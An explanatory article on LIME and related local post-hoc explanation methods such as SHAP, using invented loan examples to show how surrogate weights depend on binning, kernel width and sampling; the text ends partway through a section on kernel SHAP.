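# LIME and similar local explanations: what they can and cannot say about an individual classification

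## What is a local explanation of a classification meant to tell us?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for explaining why a machine-learning system classified a particular case as it did. It produces a short list of the inputs that counted most for or against the result, each with a number. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) still ranks it among the most prominent ways of explaining a model without looking inside it. Related methods produce similar lists. LIME belongs to a wider family, after-the-fact explanations of single outputs, which *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes as the most prominent way of getting an explanation today. These explanations matter because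 automated systems now help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview.

### From factors to a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or borrowers who will repay and those who will default. It computes a score, usually a probability, from features such as an applicant's income or whether an e-mail contains a certain word. To turn the score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the decision changes.

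A lender might use a classifier to estimate each applicant's risk of default, and decline everyone with an estimated risk of 20% or more. The lender would refuse both an applicant with an estimated risk of 20.4% and one with an estimated risk of 45%. Their refusal letters may be identical, but the margin, which is the distance between the estimated risk and the threshold, is 0.4 percentage points for the first applicant and 25 for the second.

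People choose thresholds for reasons that the scores do not contain. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten classifiers to identify people who had had a heart attack from the answers of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. They set the threshold to catch at least 85% of the cases. At that setting, one of their models flagged 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women, along with about a third of the people who had never had one. When the researchers gave men and women separate thresholds, the gap between the sexes shrank to about one percentage point. This changed some people's classifications, although the model and its scores stayed the same.

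Ribeiro and colleagues formally define the classifier's output as the probability of a class or, alternatively, a yes or no. LIME's list of factors therefore normally explains a score, but does not explain why the threshold is set where it is.

### One output or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one output of a classifier, while a global explanation concerns its behavior across all the cases it might receive. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a loan model that uses age, income and the ratio of debt to income. The model turns down an applicant whose debt ratio is low but whose income is too small. Income alone is a good explanation for this applicant, since other applicants with the same income would probably get the same answer whatever their age. Across the whole population, income alone may explain rather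 little if the model's decisions depend on income and debt in combination. In that case, the two factors together explain more, because they sort applicants into groups, such as those with high income and low debt, that the model treats consistently.

Koriche and Bounia measure the quality of a local explanation by keeping the applicant's values for the factors it names and drawing the remaining factors at random. The quality is the probability that the classifier still gives the same label. Their global measure averages that probability over all applicants, so a set of factors can score very high for one applicant and low on average.

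LIME instead defines local as close to the case being explained. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a similar definition, in which a local explanation of a case is a simple model whose outputs stay close to the classifier's for every possible case within a distance *r* of that case. A global explanation has to do the same for all the cases on which people intend to use the classifier. Researchers call the simple model a surrogate and use fidelity to mean how closely its outputs match the classifier's.

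Local explanations are attractive in practice because a complex classifier may have no simple approximation that works for every input, while a simple model may approximate it well enough around a single patient or applicant. However, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, a factor can be important around one case and unimportant for the model as a whole, or the other way round.

### Explaining a model afterwards, or building a readable one

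People can read a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms directly, but they need a separate method, applied after training, to interpret a large neural network. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* calls these approaches interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability. LIME is post-hoc, and the chapter describes its output as a kind of model on top of the model, which may make it a poor fit for justifying high-stakes decisions.

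Lenders are familiar with this choice from statistical credit scoring, which goes back to 1941, when Durand analysed instalment loans with a technique for separating groups. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), machine learning entered the field by challenging existing methods on performance, and in a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers, models that pool many smaller models gained three to five points on a standard measure of how well scores separate good loans from bad. Pooled models are hard to read, so some researchers applied LIME or similar methods to the finished model, while others kept a readable formula at the core and added a more complex correction.

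Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against explaining opaque models afterwards when the stakes are high. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, Rudin argues, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. Even when an explanation gives the same predictions as the model, it can misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule that a person is high-risk because they are black, but that rule would be a false account of what the model computes.

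Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, take the opposing view in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), arguing that using only readable models reduces accuracy and flexibility. For instance, a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative has to handle an enormous vocabulary as well as negation, which no short set of rules can do. A separate explanation method also lets a developer replace the model without retraining the people who read the explanations. Ribeiro et al. concede that a black box may be unacceptable where someone needs an exact explanation, and that readable models may be preferable where they are just as accurate.

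In the heart-attack study, after Bin Tareaf and colleagues had removed two factors that reveal the diagnosis, the readable model scored 0.843 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The best of the other nine models scored 0.844. Rudin looks right that readable models can be just as accurate on survey data of this sort. The credit benchmark suggests the opposite, and we can't conclude much about text or images from either result. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a paper on lending models, also observes that even readable designs such as trees, rule lists and additive formulas become harder to follow as they grow. Still, a lender with a table of meaningful factors needs evidence to claim that it had to use a black box. LIME is for cases where someone has decided to use a black box anyway, or where the person who wants an explanation had no say in the choice of model.

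### The promise of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME with the example of a patient whom a model predicts has the flu. LIME picks out a few items from the patient's record: sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Each item has a weight, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. With this list, they wrote, a doctor "can make an informed decision about whether to trust the model's prediction."

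The explanation is useful only if the doctor already has a good idea of what flu looks like and can check the list of reasons against that knowledge. Sneezing and headache make sense as reasons, but the patient's identification number would not. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a real dataset in which that number correlated heavily with the diagnosis, a flaw that is very hard to spot from the predictions alone but obvious once the number appears in the list. They found a similar problem in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. The list for one message contained the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. The classifier was using words from e-mail headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group.

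A doctor has to decide whether to trust a prediction enough to act on it for a particular patient, while a hospital has to decide whether to trust the model enough to use it at all. A single explanation addresses the doctor's decision. For the hospital's decision, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing people a varied selection of cases, each with its explanation, because one case reveals too little about how the model handles others.

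They also require the list to be short and in terms its reader understands, because nobody can take in hundreds of weights. It must have local fidelity, meaning that it matches how the model behaves for cases like this one. The method must also work for any classifier. In a plain-language article, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained that the symptoms highlighted for the flu patient may represent the model faithfully for similar patients, but probably not for all patients. The list does not show how similar another patient must be. Later that year, in *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) identified this as a weakness of such explanations that may lead people into error.

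### A declined loan

The doctor is a rather favourable case because doctors have expert knowledge and can overrule the model. A rejected loan applicant has neither advantage and wants something else from an explanation.

Return to the applicant with the score of 20.4%. The figures are invented, and small enough to check by hand. The count starts from a baseline risk of 10%, and each factor then moves the estimate up or down:

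| Factor | Effect on estimated risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.0 |
| High debt | +6.0 |
| Short credit history | +3.0 |
| High card use (much of the card limit taken up) | +2.0 |
| One recent credit inquiry (another lender looked up the applicant's record) | +0.6 |
| Long job tenure | −1.2 |
| **Score** | **20.4** |

The threshold is 20%, so the lender declines the application. The applicant does not get to see the table. What arrives, if the lender uses a method like LIME and limits the list to three items, is this:

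1. High debt: +6.0
2. Short credit history: +3.0
3. High card use: +2.0

The number of factors, here three, is a setting that whoever runs the method has to choose in advance, as the textbook chapter *LIME* explains. A longer list can follow the classifier more closely but is harder to read. The chapter counts brevity among the method's strengths because people like explanations that select a few causes. The applicant's list leaves out the credit inquiry and the job tenure, along with the baseline, the score and the threshold.

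Günther and colleagues hold that any explanation must at least tell the applicant something the refusal did not make plain. Of all the classifiers the lender might plausibly be using, the applicant's score rules out those that would have scored this applicant differently. An explanation is informative only if it rules out more, and does so in a way that narrows down how the classifier could treat other cases. Whether a list of factors passes this test depends on what the reader already knows about the classifier. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP, a method that also gives each factor a weight, fails if the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth and passes if the tree is known to be shallow, but a rejected applicant will seldom know whether it is.

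Even if the list passed that test, it might not answer the applicant's question. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised in their case for model-agnostic methods that people need different things from an explanation. Some want the evidence for a result, some want the evidence against it, and some want to know what the model would have done had the facts been different.

Our applicant might first ask which factor weighed most. High debt ranks first at 6.0 points, but the applicant would also need to know what those points are measured against. A different applicant might ask how the factors worked together, such as whether high debt would count for as much in someone with a long credit history, or whether the lender's classifier penalizes the two in combination. And anyone who learns that they missed a loan by 0.4 points will want to know which of these facts would have had to be different for the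 application to be approved.

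## How does LIME produce its list of main factors?

LIME never looks inside the lender's classifier. It changes some of the applicant's details, sends the changed versions to the classifier and records the scores that come back. It does this thousands of times for a single explanation and then fits a simple formula to the results. The steps are:

1. Translate the case into components that are either present or absent, such as the words of a message.
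2. Make altered copies of the case by switching some components off.
3. Get the classifier's score for each copy.
4. Give each copy a number for how close it is to the original case.
5. Fit a short linear formula, the surrogate, that predicts the scores from the components, with close copies counting for more.
6. Report the largest coefficients of the formula as the list of main factors.

### Words, patches and bins

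A classifier's inputs may mean nothing to a reader. Many text classifiers, for example, first turn each word into an embedding, a long row of numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore keep two versions of every case. The classifier receives the original inputs, while the surrogate receives a row with a one for each component that is present and a zero for each that is absent. The choice of components depends on the type of data.

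In a text, the components are the words. Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* takes the sentence "I hate this movie" and makes copies with words removed, such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". The textbook chapter *LIME* uses a deep decision tree that detects spam among YouTube comments. The tree gives "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. The copy "Christmas Song visit my ;)" scores only 0.17, as do other copies without "channel!", while copies that keep the word stay at 0.99. LIME gives "channel!" a large positive weight and gives "visit" and the smiley zero. For a harmless comment, "PSY is a good guy", every weight is zero because the tree's prediction stays the same whichever word LIME removes.

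For images, LIME removes patches of neighboring pixels with similar colors, called superpixels, because removing single pixels would hardly change a classifier's score. It removes a patch by painting it over. Ribeiro and colleagues used gray, while the public software uses the patch's own average color unless the user picks another. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network had labeled "electric guitar". The patches with the largest positive weights included the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments. When there are several possible classes, LIME fits a separate surrogate for each one.

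Tables are harder because a value such as an applicant's income can't simply be deleted. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the software does instead. It divides the range of each numerical factor into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. A component is then a statement such as "this applicant's debt ratio is in the top quarter". To make a copy, the software picks a bin at random for each factor and draws a value inside it, using the average and spread of the training data in that bin. The component is one if the copy's value is in the applicant's bin and zero otherwise. For a factor with categories, such as type of housing, the software picks a category according to how common it is in the training data. An entry in a LIME list for a table therefore usually names a factor and a range, such as "debt ratio above 0.43".

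The software draws each factor separately, so even if age and job tenure are correlated in the training data, they aren't in the copies. Some copies describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Most copies are also very unlike the applicant. With four equal bins, a copy matches the applicant's bin on only about one factor in four. With ten factors, a typical copy differs from the applicant in seven or eight of them, and only about two copies in 5,000 differ in two or fewer. The textbook chapter calls it problematic that LIME samples from the middle of the training data rather than from around the case, but adds that this makes it more likely that some copies get a different prediction, which gives LIME something to learn from. The source file *lime tabular* has an option to sample around the case, but it has an effect only if the user turns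 the bins off.

The classifier then scores every copy. This is usually the slow part, and how long it takes depends on the classifier's speed and the number of copies, but not on the size of the training data. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one output of a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees, here 1,000) in less than three seconds, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one output of the Inception network took about ten minutes. Their definition allows a classifier that answers only yes or no, but the software for tables stops with an error unless the classifier returns probabilities.

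### What the surrogate minimizes

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a single formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

In words, the explanation is whichever simple model has the smallest sum of error and complexity. The symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The case to explain |
| f | The classifier, so that f(x) is its score for the case |
| G | The kinds of simple model allowed, such as linear formulas or short decision trees |
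| g | One model from G, a candidate for the surrogate |
| πₓ | The closeness of a copy to x |
| L | The loss: how badly g reproduces the scores of f near x |
| Ω(g) | The complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of factors in a formula |
| ξ(x) | The explanation: the g that wins |

"Argmin" means the model that makes the expression in brackets as small as possible. In practice G is nearly always the set of linear formulas, in which each component has a weight and the surrogate adds up the weights of the components that are present. (The software also fits a constant, the score when every component is absent.) The loss is then

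L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a copy in the form that the classifier reads, and z′ is the same copy as a row of ones and zeros. For each copy, LIME takes the difference between the classifier's score and the surrogate's, squares it and multiplies it by the copy's closeness. Σ means that LIME adds up the results for all copies. A copy with a closeness of 0.5 counts half as much as one with a closeness of 1.

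For linear formulas, the complexity term Ω(g) sets a limit on length and does not trade length off against error. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the formula uses at most K factors and to infinity if it uses more. A formula with K factors therefore has no larger penalty than a formula with one, and a formula with K + 1 factors is excluded however well it fits. The user chooses K, and LIME then minimizes the loss within that limit.

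### How close is close?

The paper defines closeness with an exponential kernel, a function that equals 1 for the case itself and falls toward 0 as copies become more different:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the case and the copy, and σ (sigma) is the kernel width. A small σ makes closeness fall quickly as D grows, so only very similar copies influence the surrogate, while a large σ lets distant copies count too.

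Sources disagree on the default width for tables. The documentation of the public software, *lime package*, and the textbook chapter give it as 0.75 times the square root of the number of factors, while Garreau and von Luxburg multiply the number of factors by 0.75 before taking the square root. With ten factors, the widths are 2.37 and 2.74 respectively. The first version is correct, because the code in *lime tabular* multiplies the square root by 0.75. The error doesn't affect Garreau and von Luxburg's results, which they prove for any width. The code also takes the square root of the exponential in the 2016 paper's formula, so closeness in the software is exp(−D² / 2σ²), which falls more slowly with distance than the paper's formula at the same width.

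In a table with bins, D² is the number of factors for which the copy landed in a different bin from the case. An income just across the edge of a bin adds as much to D² as an income at the far end of the range. A copy that differs from the applicant in every factor has a closeness of exp(−0.89), or 0.41, so it still counts 41% as much as the applicant. This figure is the same for five factors or fifty, because the default width grows with their number.

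The defaults for text and images are much stricter, as the last two rows of this table show. They follow from the formulas in the code.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | A word | A patch of similar pixels | A value in the same bin |
| How LIME alters it | Deletes the word | Paints over the patch | Draws a new value |
| Number of copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine, from 0 to 100 | Cosine, from 0 to 1 | Euclidean |
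| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of factors) |
| Closeness if half the components change | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Closeness if all of them change | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

Cosine distance here depends only on the share of components that the copy keeps. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance. The widths for text and images amount to the same setting on different scales, which is why the numbers look so different.

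None of these numbers comes from a theory of how wide a neighborhood should be, and the textbook chapter finds no explanation for the 0.75. It shows a classifier with a single factor where three kernel widths produce three different surrogates at the same point, so the factor's effect could come out as positive, negative or zero. The chapter describes this as the biggest problem with using LIME on tabular data, and its only advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense.

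Later methods have mostly tried to choose better copies. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, keep the same weighted loss but pick the copies in rounds. Their method, EAGLE, fits a first surrogate to a few copies and then generates a pool of new candidates. It multiplies each candidate's closeness by a measure of the surrogate's uncertainty about it, and sends only the highest-ranking candidates to the classifier. Among the earlier variants they describe, GLIME draws its copies from a region near the case, and US-LIME selects copies that are close both to the case and to the point where the decision changes. Tilia keeps the copies but replaces the linear formula with a decision tree.

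### Cutting the list to K factors

Finding the best formula with exactly K factors would mean trying a huge number of combinations, so LIME instead uses the Lasso, a method that fits a formula while penalizing the total size of its weights. If the penalty is strong enough, every weight is zero. As the penalty is reduced, factors enter the formula one after another, and LIME stops when there are K of them. It then discards the Lasso's weights, which the penalty has shrunk toward zero, and fits new ones to the K chosen factors by ordinary weighted least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues call this procedure K-Lasso.

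The public software offers the Lasso but uses other methods by default. If the user asks for six factors or fewer, it starts with an empty formula and keeps adding whichever factor improves the fit most. For longer lists, including the default of ten factors for text and tables, it fits a formula with all the factors and keeps those with the largest weights, positive or negative. It then makes the final fit with ridge regression, which pulls the weights slightly toward zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with 5,000 copies and a reasonably large kernel width, the results are indistinguishable from those of least squares.

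LIME shows the user the chosen factors in order of the size of their weights. In his blog post, Ribeiro explains how to read the weights, using a newsgroup message that a random forest had classified as atheist with a probability of 0.57. "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the message's header, had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. The surrogate therefore predicts a probability of 0.31 without them, and the forest's prediction was close to that when Ribeiro deleted both words.

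### A surrogate worked by hand

If only high debt and short credit history can vary, the declined applicant has four possible versions. In the invented table of effects, high debt adds 6 points and a short history adds 3, so the four scores are 20.4, 17.4, 14.4 and 11.4. The formula "11.4, plus 6 for high debt, plus 3 for short history" reproduces all of them exactly. When a classifier simply adds up its factors, each version's closeness to the original applicant makes no difference to the result.

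Now suppose the lender's classifier penalizes a short history only in people with high debt. The first three scores stay the same, but the last becomes 14.4, and no formula of this kind can match all four. With two factors, the default kernel width is 0.75 × √2, about 1.06, which gives a closeness of 0.64 for one change and 0.41 for two.

| Version | High debt | Short history | Classifier's score | Closeness | Surrogate's score |
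|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 1 | 1 | 20.4 | 1.00 | 19.9 |
| History changed | 1 | 0 | 17.4 | 0.64 | 18.1 |
| Debt changed | 0 | 1 | 14.4 | 0.64 | 15.1 |
| Both changed | 0 | 0 | 14.4 | 0.41 | 13.3 |

Each change multiplies the closeness by the same 0.64, and this makes the least-squares fit easy to do by hand. The weight of a factor is the average score of the versions that have it minus the average score of the versions that don't, with each version counting according to its closeness. For high debt:

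- With it: (1.00 × 20.4 + 0.64 × 17.4) / 1.64 = 19.23
- Without it: both versions score 14.40
- Weight: 19.23 − 14.40 = 4.83

For short history:

- With it: (1.00 × 20.4 + 0.64 × 14.4) / 1.64 = 18.06
- Without it: (0.64 × 17.4 + 0.41 × 14.4) / 1.05 = 16.23
- Weight: 18.06 − 16.23 = 1.83

The constant is 13.3, so the surrogate is "13.3, plus 4.8 for high debt, plus 1.8 for short history". LIME would report high debt at +4.8 and short history at +1.8. If the lender had set K to 1, only high debt would remain on the list.

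The kernel width affects these numbers a good deal. If all four versions counted equally, the weights would be 4.5 and 1.5. With a very narrow kernel, they would be close to 6 and 3, since the version with both changes would hardly count. So the reported weight of a short history can double for the same applicant and classifier.

### Does LIME find the factors that a classifier uses?

To test this, Ribeiro and colleagues needed to know which words a classifier really used, so they chose two types that can be read directly, a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression. The regression adds up weights for a small number of words and converts the total into a probability. They trained both types to separate positive from negative reviews, using 1,600 book reviews and 1,600 DVD reviews, and kept another 400 of each for testing. They limited both to at most ten words for any review. Each explanation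 method then listed up to ten words for every test review, and the researchers measured what share of the words the classifier really used were on the list.

With 15,000 copies of each review, LIME found more than 90% of the right words on average, for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews. The researchers compared it with two other methods. The greedy method repeatedly removes the word that contributes most to the prediction, until the prediction changes or ten words have been removed. The Parzen method builds one smooth approximation of the classifier for all reviews and checks which words change it fastest at the review in question. Parzen found rather few of the right words. The greedy method did about as well as Parzen on logistic regressions but much worse on trees, because removing a single word often has no effect on a tree's prediction.

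Suppose a decision tree classifies a review as negative if it contains "boring" or "refund", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the classification, so a method that deletes one word at a time would pick neither. LIME deletes many words at once, so some of its altered copies of the review lack both words, and the scores of those copies show that the two words matter.

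The 90% figure is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right words when a classifier uses only a few. It doesn't measure whether the weights are accurate, since a list with the right ten words and entirely wrong weights would still have scored 100%. The test also used three times as many copies as the software uses by default.

A second test did use the weights. The researchers declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words from the review changed it. A simulated user then had to decide from the explanation alone which predictions to trust. With LIME, this user subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy words on the list and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. Over 100 runs, LIME beat the greedy method, Parzen and a random choice of words for all four kinds of classifier tested, including a random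 forest that used word embeddings. However, the comparison somewhat favored LIME over the greedy and random methods. Those methods give no weights, so their simulated user rejected any prediction with even one untrustworthy word on its list. Some of LIME's lead over these two must come from having weights at all, whether or not they were very accurate.

The third test examined whether explanations help a user choose the better of two classifiers. The researchers added ten meaningless features to the reviews. In the training data and the data for comparing classifiers, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so a classifier could learn to rely on it. In the final test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% on the comparison data but by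 at least 5% on the final test data. A simulated user read a few explanations from each forest, marked any meaningless features in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, the simulated user chose the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's.

Choosing the explained cases well helped, especially when the simulated user saw only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them with a procedure called submodular pick. It gives each factor an overall importance based on its weights across many explanations, then selects cases one at a time, each time taking the case whose list adds the most important factors not yet covered. The simulated users were short programs given the exact features to distrust, and the paper later reports experiments with people.

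### When no short list is faithful

Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of LIME. First, its yes/no components can't express everything that a classifier may respond to. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, no selection of patches will explain the label, because the tint is in all of them. Second, LIME fits a linear formula, and there may be no faithful one if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the case. LIME will still produce a list, because some formula always has the smallest loss.

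Their remedy was to estimate fidelity from the altered copies and show the estimate to the user. They also suggested using it to choose between kinds of surrogate, such as a linear formula or a tree, but left that for later work. The software calculates fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces, with close copies again counting for more. An R² of 1 is a perfect match. The software returns R² along with the weights, but the documented options for its standard display cover only the weights and the predicted values, so a lender would have to pass R² on separately.

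Even then, R² measures the fit across all the copies, and with tabular data most of them look little like the applicant. The surrogate above has an R² of 0.93, but it gives the applicant a score of 19.9%, just under the 20% threshold, so a lender who used the surrogate instead of the classifier would have approved the loan.

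## What does a weight in the list measure?

The declined applicant's list begins with high debt, at +6.0 points. Most readers would take this to mean that the debt raised the estimated risk by six points, and to understand that rise they need to know its starting point. In the invented table of effects, each factor was either present or absent, so the starting point was an applicant without that factor. A real debt ratio can take any value, and LIME and SHAP use different starting points.

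### The formula behind a LIME weight

Garreau and von Luxburg calculated the values that LIME's weights for tables settle on as the number of copies grows. They studied the software's default procedure for numerical factors, except that they did not shorten the list. If the kernel is wide enough for all copies to count about equally, a factor's weight approaches

weight = p / (p − 1) × (average score in the applicant's bin − overall average score)

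where p is the number of bins. Both averages are over LIME's altered copies, and the first includes only the copies whose value for this factor falls in the same bin as the applicant's.

Suppose the applicant's debt ratio is in the top quarter. Copies with top-quarter debt have an average estimated risk of 19%, while the average for all copies is 10%. With the default four bins, the weight of the debt ratio is 4/3 × (19 − 10) = 12 points. The factor of 4/3 is needed because the overall average includes the applicant's own bin. The copies in the other three bins must average 7%, and 19 − 7 = 12.

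So the weight is the average score of the copies that share the applicant's bin minus the average score of the copies that don't. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for narrower kernels is longer, but it simplifies to the same difference, with copies closer to the applicant counting more. This rule, which does not use the applicant's own score, gave 4.8 and 1.8 points for the surrogate worked by hand.

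### Averages over people unlike the applicant

The default kernel for tables is close to the wide case. With ten factors, each difference between a copy and the applicant reduces the copy's closeness by only about 9%, and most copies differ on seven or eight factors. A narrower kernel would make the weights more local, but as the width approaches zero, only copies that match the applicant in every bin count, and all the weights shrink to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory.

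The drawback of a wide kernel is that a factor can get a weight because of what the classifier does far from the case. Suppose a classifier with two factors adds 16 points of risk for applicants who have both top-quarter debt and a credit history in the shortest quarter, and nothing for anyone else. Our applicant has top-quarter debt but a very long history, so no change in debt would affect the score. But a quarter of the copies with top-quarter debt have a short history, and these raise the average score for top-quarter debt to 4 points above the average for the other copies. With a wide kernel, LIME therefore gives the applicant's debt a weight of +4.

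Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with a decision tree whose output was flat except for one bump. Cases far from the bump still got a large weight for a factor if their value for that factor fell within the bump's range. They point out that such overlaps are less common when there are many factors.

The formula also uses only the applicant's bins, so two people who fall into the same bin on every factor get the same weights, apart from random variation in the copies. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on wine data by explaining the prediction for one wine and then for others from the same combination of bins. The classifier may give these cases quite different scores, and a single surrogate cannot match them all. With five factors and four bins each, there are 1,024 combinations, so a lender with 100,000 applicants would have about a hundred in each, on average. With ten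 factors there are over a million combinations, and few applicants would share one. Anyone who thinks exact values matter can use more bins or turn binning off.

LIME varies the factors as if they were unrelated, so both averages are over artificial people, some of whom couldn't exist. The average over the lender's real applicants could differ from the 10% in the example. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, consider this disqualifying. They argue that an explanation should rest on unaltered data, because a classifier's behavior on cases that would never occur is irrelevant. They accept that artificial cases help show how a classifier behaves across its whole range of inputs, but see little practical use for that. An auditor looking for odd behavior might disagree, but an applicant has more reason to object to artificial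 cases, since the weight may partly reflect scores for people who don't exist.

### Where LIME gets it right

The same analysis shows that if a classifier, however complicated, ignores a factor entirely, LIME gives that factor a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this with a model that ignored six of the factors in the wine data, and all six got weights close to zero. If a classifier adds up a separate effect for each factor, each weight depends only on its own factor's effect.

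If the classifier is a linear formula, each weight is proportional to the factor's true coefficient. The multiplier is the factor's average value in the applicant's bin minus its average value in the other bins, so it depends on which bin the applicant falls in. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had already proved the proportionality for a simplified version of LIME.

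For example, suppose that each percentage point of debt ratio adds 0.2 points of risk, that debt ratios range evenly from 0 to 100%, and that the applicant's is 55%. With four bins, the applicant is in the third, where the average is 62.5%. The other three bins together average 45.8%. Multiplying the difference of 16.7 percentage points by 0.2 gives a weight of 3.3 points. With five bins, the applicant is in the middle one, which averages 50%. The other four together also average 50%, so the weight is zero, although the classifier uses debt in the same way as before.

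Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten factors. Changing from four bins to five brought all ten weights close to zero. So although an unused factor always gets a zero weight, the classifier may still use a factor whose weight is zero.

### A weight can change its sign

For text, LIME makes copies of the document with words deleted, instead of using bins. It picks at random how many distinct words to delete and then which ones, so copies lose about half of them on average. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) found that with a wide kernel, a word's weight depends on how the average score of the copies that keep that word compares with the same average for the other words.

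They too found that LIME handles simple classifiers well. One of their test models gave a score of 1 to any text that contained "food", or both "about" and "everything", and 0 to all others. In a restaurant review with 35 different words, LIME gave those three words large weights and the rest weights near zero.

With other models, the sign of a weight could depend on the kernel width. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one text as they changed the width. The weight was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25 on this scale, so someone who used it would conclude that "came" counted in favor of the classification, while someone who used 0.1 would conclude the opposite about the same text and classifier.

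Garreau and von Luxburg also saw weights change sign with tabular data, and warned that factors with such weights may rank high enough to appear on the user's list. If the sign of a factor's weight changes with the width, the lender has no good reason to tell the applicant that the factor counted for or against them.

### Shapley values

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Several players earn something together, and they want to divide it according to what each contributed. A player's contribution depends on who else is already playing, so Shapley proposed in 1953 to average it over all the orders in which the players could join. In SHAP, the players are the factors and the earnings are the score. The Shapley value of factor j is

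φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | The number of factors |
| S | A set of factors that does not include j. The sum runs over all such sets |
| \|S\| | The number of factors in S |
| v(S) | The average score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values |
| ! | Factorial: 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 |

The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in the set S come before factor j. The second is the change in the score when j joins S.

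The hand-worked example from the last section shows the full method. In that example, a short history affects the score only for people with high debt. The scores were 20.4 with both factors, 17.4 with high debt alone and 14.4 without high debt. The baseline is an applicant with neither factor.

| Order | Change from high debt | Change from short history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | +3.0 | +3.0 |
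| History first | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **+4.5** | **+1.5** |

The two values add up to 6.0, the gap between the applicant's 20.4 and the baseline's 14.4. LIME's weights for the same example did not add up to this gap.

The exact calculation quickly becomes too long as factors are added. With 30, there are about 537 million sets S for each factor, so the software samples them. The calculation also needs a definition of an absent factor. As Li and Ting explain, one approach is to retrain the classifier without the factor, but it isn't feasible to do this for every set. The usual implementation keeps the classifier and takes a collection of background cases, often from the training data. In each case, it replaces the values of the factors in S with the applicant's and leaves the others unchanged, then averages the scores across cases. Like LIME, it therefore runs the classifier on invented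 applicants.

Another version of SHAP fills the gaps only with values that are plausible given the factors already in S. This avoids combinations of values that no real person could have, but a factor the classifier never uses can get a large weight just because it is correlated with one the classifier does use.

### How SHAP's regression differs from LIME's

Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any classifier, estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear formula to the scores of altered copies. Garreau and von Luxburg describe its regression as very close to LIME's, with two main differences: kernel SHAP does not sort values into bins, and it weights the copies so that the result equals the Shapley values.

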